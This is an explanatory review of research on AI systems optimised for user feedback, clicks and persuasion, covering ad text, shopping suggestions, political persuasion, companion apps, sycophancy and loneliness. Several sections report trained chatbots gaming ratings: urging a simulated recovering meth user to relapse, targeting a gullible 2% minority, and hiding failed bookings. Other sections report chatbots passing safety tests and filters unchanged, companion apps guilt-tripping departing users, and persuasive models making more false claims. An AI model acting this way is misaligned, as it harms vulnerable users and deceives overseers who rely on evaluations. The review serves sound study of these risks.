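These results support a simpler claim than the one in the news-app example. The chatbots mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had, rather than changing users to get higher scores from them later. Williams and colleagues so call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper changes to a person. Their conversations had only one or two scored replies. When they tried horizons of up to ten, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. The short horizon didn't prevent harm in this experiment,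 and it remains unclear whether a chatbot would learn to change users for the sake of later scores.

### Singling out 2% of users

Some people with a gambling problem would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues ran a second version of the therapy setting in which most users preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, similar to a chatbot's memory feature. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their bad habits while treating everyone else properly.

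In a made-up example, 98% of users rate an honest reply 8 out of 10 and an encouraging one 2, while the remaining 2%, who are gameable, rate the honest reply 5 and the encouraging one 9. A chatbot that treats everyone alike gets an average rating of 7.94 if it is honest and 2.14 if it is encouraging. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart does best by encouraging the gameable users and being honest with everyone else, which raises the average to 8.02. The gain is only 0.08 points, but the reward includes no penalty for this behaviour, and an operator who looks at the average would see a slightly better chatbot.

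The model also learned to target gameable users without the word "gullible" in its notes. In one follow-up, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group even faster, possibly because calling someone gullible had made it more careful at first. In another follow-up, both groups began with identical situations, so the model could learn who was gameable only from their replies. It could partly tell them apart, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, who wouldn't have rewarded it for doing so.

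Half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, so guessing that a user was gameable was much less risky than it would be if only 2% were. With the made-up ratings, encouraging someone gets a higher rating on average only if the chance that they are gameable is above 60%. If the starting chance is 2%, a clue would have to be about 74 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise the chance to 60%. Explicit notes can be that informative, and a long chat history might be, but a slightly needy tone in one message probably can't be. The experiments therefore don't show that a chatbot can find a 2% minority from subtle hints.

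Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. A simulated man who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier was exhausted and afraid of losing his job. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small dose. In its reasoning, it presented this as good for him and mentioned the need "to keep him coming back to therapy". When the notes said he was open to other ways of managing stress, it urged him not to relapse.

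The researchers were struck by how consistently the model justified whatever had earned good ratings, since its training had included no written reasoning. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Their instructions also repeatedly pressed the model for its deepest motives, which may have drawn out some of the more sinister ones.

### Safety tests and fixes that missed the behaviour

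Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The scores often hardly differed from the original model's, even for models trained with only gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original.

One sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests wrong ones. In the other, the model gives feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. A chatbot could do well on both and still encourage a dependent user to gamble, because neither test includes such a user. The toxicity test detects offensive language, so it could miss the harmful replies in the therapy setting, which were often warm and supportive.

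The first fix was to mix standard safety examples into each round. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the test scores, so a developer who relied on the tests might have concluded that the fix had worked.

The second fix used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

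In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from reporting false bookings. Instead, the chatbot learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter was well placed to catch this because it had access to the error, which the user couldn't see, and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. But a remark about the weather looks like ordinary advice and becomes suspicious only when it regularly follows a failed booking.

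In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. If each round of training keeps the most indulgent replies that pass the filter, the average reply can drift beyond what the filter is meant to allow.

These results come from particular filters and one small model, so they don't show that filtering can't work. A judge that compared many conversations might have detected the link between booking errors and talk about the weather.

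### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues tested whether manipulation can emerge, and they don't claim to measure how often it does. They acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting, users who chose the harmful action had a good experience, which raised their later ratings.

The simulated users also rated every conversation, whereas people give hearts to only about one in a thousand of Meta AI's replies. Such sparse feedback would make it harder to learn about a small minority of users, but the largest companies might still collect enough. Out of a billion replies, a 2% minority would receive 20 million and, at the same rate, give about 20,000 hearts.

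A more important difference is that the main experiments used user feedback as the only reward. Meta's trainers combined hearts with scores for helpfulness and safety, and the side effects were far milder than encouraging drug use. Mixing in safety examples only partly substitutes for this, because the examples didn't change the score of a manipulative reply. A safety reward model could have lowered that score if it recognised the manipulation.

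Because the model was small, the effect could be weaker or stronger in newer models. A newer model might have firmer safety training, or it might be better at working out which users will reward bad advice. The Gemma-2 results make it unlikely that the effect was a quirk of one model, but those models also date from 2024. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later trained language models to win over simulated audiences and found that gains in sales, votes and engagement came with more deception and disinformation, even when the models were instructed to be truthful. This extends the finding to other tasks, but the audiences were again simulated.

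Real users may also resist more than simulated ones, as Cursor's engineers argue about their coding agent. How well this resistance works depends partly on when people give feedback. Programmers currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because people will be judging a finished result. For example, a traveller who finds out at the airport that the booking assistant never bought their ticket won't give it a thumbs-up. Delaying feedback would help less with someone who still believes, months later, that the chatbot was right to encourage them.

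In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, training on human feedback led language models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were outside annotators, about whom a model usually knows nothing. Users reveal far more about themselves, so Williams and colleagues expect users' feedback to be easier to game.

In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (*The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, 2026), GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The participants were not a small, especially gullible minority, but the odds that they chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the advisers as helpful. The advisers were not trained on these ratings, but a company that had trained them that way would have seen little sign of the manipulation in the ratings.

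Manipulative replies don't always work, however. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested conversations about public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. How often a model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The share of manipulative replies, which is roughly what Williams and colleagues measured in most of their settings, may therefore be a poor guide to how much harm a chatbot would do.

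The closest case in a real product is the April 2025 version of ChatGPT, which was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its flattery was so widespread that users noticed within days. Williams and colleagues point out that, as of 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something dangerous happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That fits their results, but companion apps may attract more vulnerable people and have weaker safety training, so the feedback may not be the cause.

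Targeted manipulation would be much less visible than ChatGPT's flattery, because most users would never see it and those who did might be pleased with the replies. The lack of a public example is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A company could look for it by sending its chatbot the same message with different notes about the user and comparing the replies, as Williams and colleagues did with the man who had stopped taking methamphetamine. But testers would need to know which notes to vary, and few would think of a user's favourite colour.

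## What happens when a model is trained to sell or to change minds?

A model trained to sell or persuade usually gets somewhat better at it, and where researchers have checked its claims, it has often also become less accurate. Most of the evidence on selling comes from companies, which report clicks and orders but seldom whether the model's claims were true. Research on changing opinions relies on large experiments that measured both persuasion and accuracy.

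### Advertisements that learn from clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations on text they have written. Advertisers choose which variations to run, up to five in all. The tool's original model imitated good examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained to get more clicks.

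The training data came from tests that advertisers had already run, in which many of them tried several texts for one advertisement while keeping the picture, title and audience the same. For each pair of texts, the researchers marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as better. They trained a reward model to predict these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write texts that the reward model scored highly. One penalty discouraged long texts, and another kept AdLlama close to the model it started from.

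Advertisers mostly want purchases, but purchases are so rare that the researchers used clicks as a proxy. If one in 50 people who click goes on to buy, comparing two texts by purchases takes roughly 50 times as many views as comparing them by clicks with the same precision.

Meta tested AdLlama against the imitation model on 34,849 US advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024. The click-through rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small.

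Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which the researchers took as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions. But Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often, so some of the extra clicks in the main result may have come from the system having more texts to choose from.

The main results cover clicks, views and the number of advertisements, but not purchases or whether the texts were accurate. Advertisers have to approve each text, which gives some protection against false claims but less against exaggeration, since advertisers gain from exaggeration that works.

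### Taobao's daily updates

Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, suggests searches on its homepage before a customer has typed anything. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes these suggestions from the customer's profile and recent searches and clicks. The model's reward combines the predicted chance of a click with checks on relevance, length and repetition.

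In a 30-day test, the orders that Taobao attributed to suggested searches rose by 10.31%, and their value rose by 10.68%. However, someone who clicks on a suggested search for running shoes might have typed it anyway. The number of people using Taobao's search rose by only 0.20%, and the published results don't include the site's total orders. The effect on total purchases could therefore be much smaller than 10%.

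AdLlama learned from old advertisements, but Taobao's system is a closed loop. Every day, Taobao retrains its click-prediction model on the newest logs, then uses it to train the model that writes the suggestions. In a separate ten-day test, these daily updates to the writing model raised the click-through rate and a measure based on page views, but the size of the gains appears only in a chart. The 10.31% is the effect of the whole new system, so it is weak evidence of how much the daily updates contributed.

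In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built follow-up suggestions for a shopping assistant at Alibaba's international business. They warn that rewarding clicks may favour attractive but unhelpful suggestions, such as questions the assistant can't answer. Their own reward multiplies scores for whether the assistant can answer the question, whether the question is factually sound, and whether it moves the conversation forward, so a suggestion that scores zero on any of these earns no reward.

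Orders rose by 8.47% compared with another version trained by reinforcement learning, so a company can increase its sales while training on a reward that penalises falsehood. The test doesn't show that training on quality scores works better than training on clicks, because the other version seems to have used the same scores.

### Advertising in chatbots

ChatGPT began to carry advertisements in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By the end of August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, five times as many advertisers as in late August. OpenAI has since signed deals with two advertising-technology firms to sell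 unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

OpenAI says that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that its safeguards help keep advertisements out of conversations where someone is emotionally vulnerable (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system that selects advertisements is separate from the one that writes replies. A language model reads the conversation and suggests advertisements that might suit it.

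Separating the two systems would not rule out a slower kind of influence. If a company considered advertising revenue when choosing between two versions of its chatbot, it could pick the version whose conversations led to more purchases, even if no advertisement ever appeared in a reply. This possibility is not evidence that OpenAI chooses its models this way.

In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was testing Sponsored Agents. Someone who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. This makes the boundary between answer and advertisement less clear, because every reply comes from the seller's side. How much such an agent could change people's minds is partly a question about persuasion in general, which researchers have studied most thoroughly in politics.

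### Training a chatbot to change political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political position, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement, on a 100-point scale, between these participants and a control group.

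To train for persuasion, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, at each turn, how much the participant's opinion would change. They then used this reward model for best-of-*N* selection, as Chai had done, choosing from at least 12 candidate replies to each message.

Selecting among candidate replies made two open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

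Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could, a relative gain of 27%. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values, or to use the long, sympathetic conversations that political campaigners call "deep canvassing", worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments with information about each person added just 0.43 points, much less than people worried about personalised propaganda would expect.

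A language model with web search then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the share varied considerably with how developers had trained the models:

| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
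| Training on the most persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The 0.26-point gain could be due to chance, so the only training that made models more accurate had no clear effect on persuasion. The facts-and-evidence instruction made some models much less accurate. With it, 62% of claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

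OpenAI, not the researchers, trained the March version of GPT-4o. Its date suggests it was the late-March release that the New York Times described as sycophantic. If so, the update that made ChatGPT more flattering also made it better at changing opinions and less accurate when told to persuade. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so these effects may have separate causes.

The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average in the experiments was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from about one to between six and seven.

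### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Some of the same researchers then compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI systems were ordinary commercial models instructed to persuade, mostly by giving information.

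| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent about eight more hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

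Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held some of the AI systems to about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

So the AI seems to have been no better per reply than a well-prepared debater. Its advantage was fitting far more argument into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims without the restrictions on length and speed, compared with about 12 with them. The experiment changed both together, so it can't separate their effects. Commercial chatbots normally work under neither restriction.

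The last experiment used real money. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

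This is a big difference, but giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than setting up a monthly payment. The contest also took place in text, between strangers. A canvasser on a doorstep or a friend asking for a donation might do better.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A temporary effect may still be enough for a seller, because the sale stands after the effect fades.

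### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on feedback from a simulated audience, whereas none of the AI systems in the contest with experts learned from the people they talked to. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winning ones. In the version of the training reported below, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

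The results were:

| Arena | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Messages flagged as misleading or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's best-known result is that disinformation rose 188.6% while engagement rose 7.5%. Both numbers come from Qwen on social media, where disinformation started at only 1.7%. The summary's election figures come from two different models, with the gain in votes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. On social media, Llama's posts became more successful and contained less disinformation.

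Some of these changes may be chance. Each arena had 1,024 test items, so if the models wrote one message per item, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27. On that assumption, a rough calculation suggests that only Qwen's rise on social media is clearly too large to be chance. Llama's fall on social media is stronger statistical evidence than any of the other four rises. The best support for a general tendency is that the rate rose in five of the six cases, which is weak evidence.

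El and Zou also tested one result on people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, very close to its win rate with the simulated customers. At least for product descriptions, the simulated customers predicted real people's choices well.

Many of the false claims were small, specific details. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention a material. Another gave a bombing's death toll as 80, when the figure in the news story was at least 78.

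### Why persuasion and accuracy come apart

The political reward model predicted changes in opinion, and El and Zou's simulated audiences chose the message they preferred. Neither reward penalised false statements, which explains why training didn't protect accuracy, but not why accuracy tended to fall.

The most likely reason is that persuasion depends on how many claims a model makes. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. As a model makes more claims, it may run out of ones it can make reliably.

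Suppose a chatbot has ten strong claims about a policy, of which 90% are true, and fifteen weaker ones, of which half are true. If it uses only the strong claims, its accuracy is 90%. If it uses all 25, its accuracy falls to

(9 + 7.5)/25 = 66%.

If the link between claims and persuasion is causal, the fifteen extra claims add 15 × 0.30 = 4.5 points of persuasion, so a chatbot rewarded only for persuasion does best by using them all. If the reward also subtracts *c* points for each false claim, an extra claim raises the expected reward only when its chance of being false is below 0.30/*c*. With *c* = 1, the limit is 30%, and the chatbot does best by stopping after the ten strong claims.

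In this example, the model makes more false claims because it says more, and the falsehoods themselves don't persuade anyone. The 2025 experiments support this. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it didn't become more persuasive. Similarly, Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but won hardly any more customers.

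If that is right, a developer could remove many false claims without losing much persuasive power, especially by replacing them with true ones. But audiences give the developer little reason to do so, and training on their reactions would do little to discourage false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

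The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. Some of the AI models in the 2026 study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes an AI host that answers viewers' questions during live sales broadcasts on Taobao. The paper reports that a first revision of the host's instructions and tools raised its accuracy score from 82.4 to 92.1 but lowered its score for dealing with what viewers wanted. A second revision brought both scores to between 92 and 93. The developers could find that version because they measured accuracy separately and reviewed each change.

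### One round of training or a live loop?

Most of these models were trained once and then stayed fixed. Jiang and colleagues describe AdLlama's training as equivalent to a single round of learning from past data, and suggest using the results of its own texts to train it in later rounds. The political reward model didn't change while it was choosing replies, and Claude was given only written instructions when it raised money for charity.

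There is evidence that learning from live responses works for short commercial texts. Taobao's suggestions improved with daily training, and bandit algorithms continually adjust which marketing messages people receive. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training a model on click-through rates from live tests, aiming to beat a human-written text for the same product. But these systems learn mainly from clicks and similar responses, and none of them argues with a customer. There seems to be no comparable public test of a chatbot that learns from each sale, donation or change of opinion in its conversations.

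Such a loop could be more effective than one-off training because each round can build on what worked in the last, as happened with the simulated therapy chatbots.

Training a model to sell could be slower than people fear, because sales are rare and depend on many things besides the conversation. Meta had thousands of views for each advertisement and still found purchases too noisy to train on. A sales agent would have far fewer conversations to learn from, although each would contain more information than a click.

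The data for such a loop are becoming easier to collect. Advertisers can already send OpenAI records of who bought something after seeing an advertisement, which the company presents as a way to measure how well advertising works. The British government's AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 experiments, doesn't allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because conversations labelled with how far they changed someone's mind could be used to train persuasive models. A business that runs a sales agent could collect similar records every day, with purchases as the labels.

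## What harm to users has been shown?

Experiments have found that some deployed AI systems show people political posts they would rather not see, delay them when they try to leave, and make them more certain that they were right in a quarrel. The evidence that optimising for engagement makes people lonelier or unhappier is much weaker. Most of the clearest experiments measured reactions within minutes. Several of the longer studies compared people who chose to use a chatbot heavily with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

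### What Twitter's ranking picked out

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated the tweets from both sets, mixed in random order.

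Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. The algorithm's choices were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and people felt worse about those opponents after reading them.

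Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones (by 0.18). Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform. A company that judged the algorithm by time spent would therefore have kept it, even though users valued its political tweets less.

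Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant but more one-sided. However, the simulation chose from only about 20 tweets per person, and a platform with millions might find more civil ones from the other side.

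This is good evidence about what the algorithm selected and how people reacted to each tweet. It can't show whether those reactions lasted, because the study didn't assign anyone to use one feed or the other over time.

### Seven weeks on a different feed

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same platform after it changed owner and name. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 finished.

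Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on political views. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from those who were using the algorithm.

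Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty, hostility between supporters of the two parties, or wellbeing. The wellbeing result is fairly precise, since the published estimate and *p*-value imply that switching the algorithm on lowered average wellbeing by at most about 0.1 standard deviations. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, also found that replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed reduced use without detectably changing political attitudes.

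People can change their minds for good reasons, so a change of opinion isn't a harm in itself. X's algorithm may reflect its owner's preferences as well as the pursuit of engagement, so the experiment shows that a ranking can change political views, but not that optimising for engagement caused this change.

### Holding on to people who say goodbye

Companion apps often try to keep users who are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged a few messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, fear of missing out or a similar tactic. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for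 wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

The audit doesn't show that training on engagement caused this behaviour. Chai's training labels should discourage goodbyes, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the behaviour among the five. Language models may also have picked up clinginess from romantic fiction or from the character descriptions that users write.

To measure the effect of these tactics, the researchers built their own AI companion. After chatting with it for 15 minutes, 1,161 participants said goodbye and got one of six replies at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated their intention to stop using such an app. The neutral reply was slightly different in this experiment.

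| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

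The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, comes to about three more messages and 80 more seconds. Greater enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In another experiment, the hint made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the control group did. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the participant had repeated that they wanted to leave.

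Losing a minute is a small harm, though it could add up for someone who says goodbye to a companion several times a day. The commercial incentive is more worrying. The pleading and grabbing replies made people much more inclined to quit, so a company that measured retention might well drop them. The hint was the most effective at keeping people and had no detectable effect on their intention to quit, so an A/B test would give a company little reason to reject it.

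### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophantic advice has a similar commercial appeal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

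The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o. They instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. As with ChatGPT's April 2025 update, a company that went by users' preferences would have picked the sycophantic version.

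The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone, because the other chatbot was critical rather than neutral. If a neutral chatbot would have left people halfway between the two groups, flattery accounts for only half a point of the difference in how right people felt, and criticism for the rest. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous quarrels, so some participants may have been in the right, and the critical chatbot may have misled them.

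Another of the experiments partly avoids this second problem. In it, 804 people imagined being the person in a written dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Those who read a sycophantic answer rated themselves about two points more in the right than those who read a critical one, which put them further from the Reddit users' consensus. But the dispute wasn't their own, and both experiments measured intentions straight afterwards, not whether anyone apologised.

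*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer test, in which Americans discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI over three weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good at the time, but the researchers found no increase in intellectual humility or in connection to real-world relationships, both of which typically increase when people get support from others.

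### Heavy use and loneliness

The best-known evidence on chatbots and loneliness comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Its 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

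People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But they chose how long to chat, so this part of the result is only a correlation. Chatting may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more.

Something else may also have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 participants go through a break-up in the second week. Each becomes half a point lonelier on the four-point scale and starts chatting for ten minutes a day instead of five. At the end of the month, the heavy users will be lonelier than the rest even if the chatbot has no effect. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that wouldn't account for break-ups that happened later.

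Random assignment makes the comparisons between types of chatbot more informative. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, although this advantage shrank with heavier use. People assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent. These results still aren't fully reliable, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which varied with the assigned version, from 4.35 minutes a day for text to 6.16 for the engaging voice. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can undo part of the balance that randomisation creates.

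Average loneliness fell slightly over the four-week trial. There was no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain the drop as easily as ChatGPT could.

The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used a survey of more than 4,000 users and an automated analysis of over 3 million conversations. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, so averages over all users could hide harm to this group.

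### Companions and wellbeing

Companion apps attract more of this kind of use. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People who used chatbots more intensely reported higher wellbeing. The 11.8% who gave companionship as their main reason for use reported lower wellbeing than others who used chatbots just as intensely.

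The researchers also measured companionship from how people described their chatbots and from the chat histories that 237 of them shared, and found the same link with lower wellbeing both ways. The finding that the link is stronger among intense users is less certain, because it was statistically significant only when the researchers measured companionship by people's stated main reason for using chatbots.

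The researchers acknowledge that their survey can't show whether companion chatbots lower wellbeing. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and they also tended to have lower wellbeing. The paper's statistical model links intense use to higher wellbeing, and more strongly for people with smaller social networks. Stanford University's (2026) news article instead says that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with small networks.

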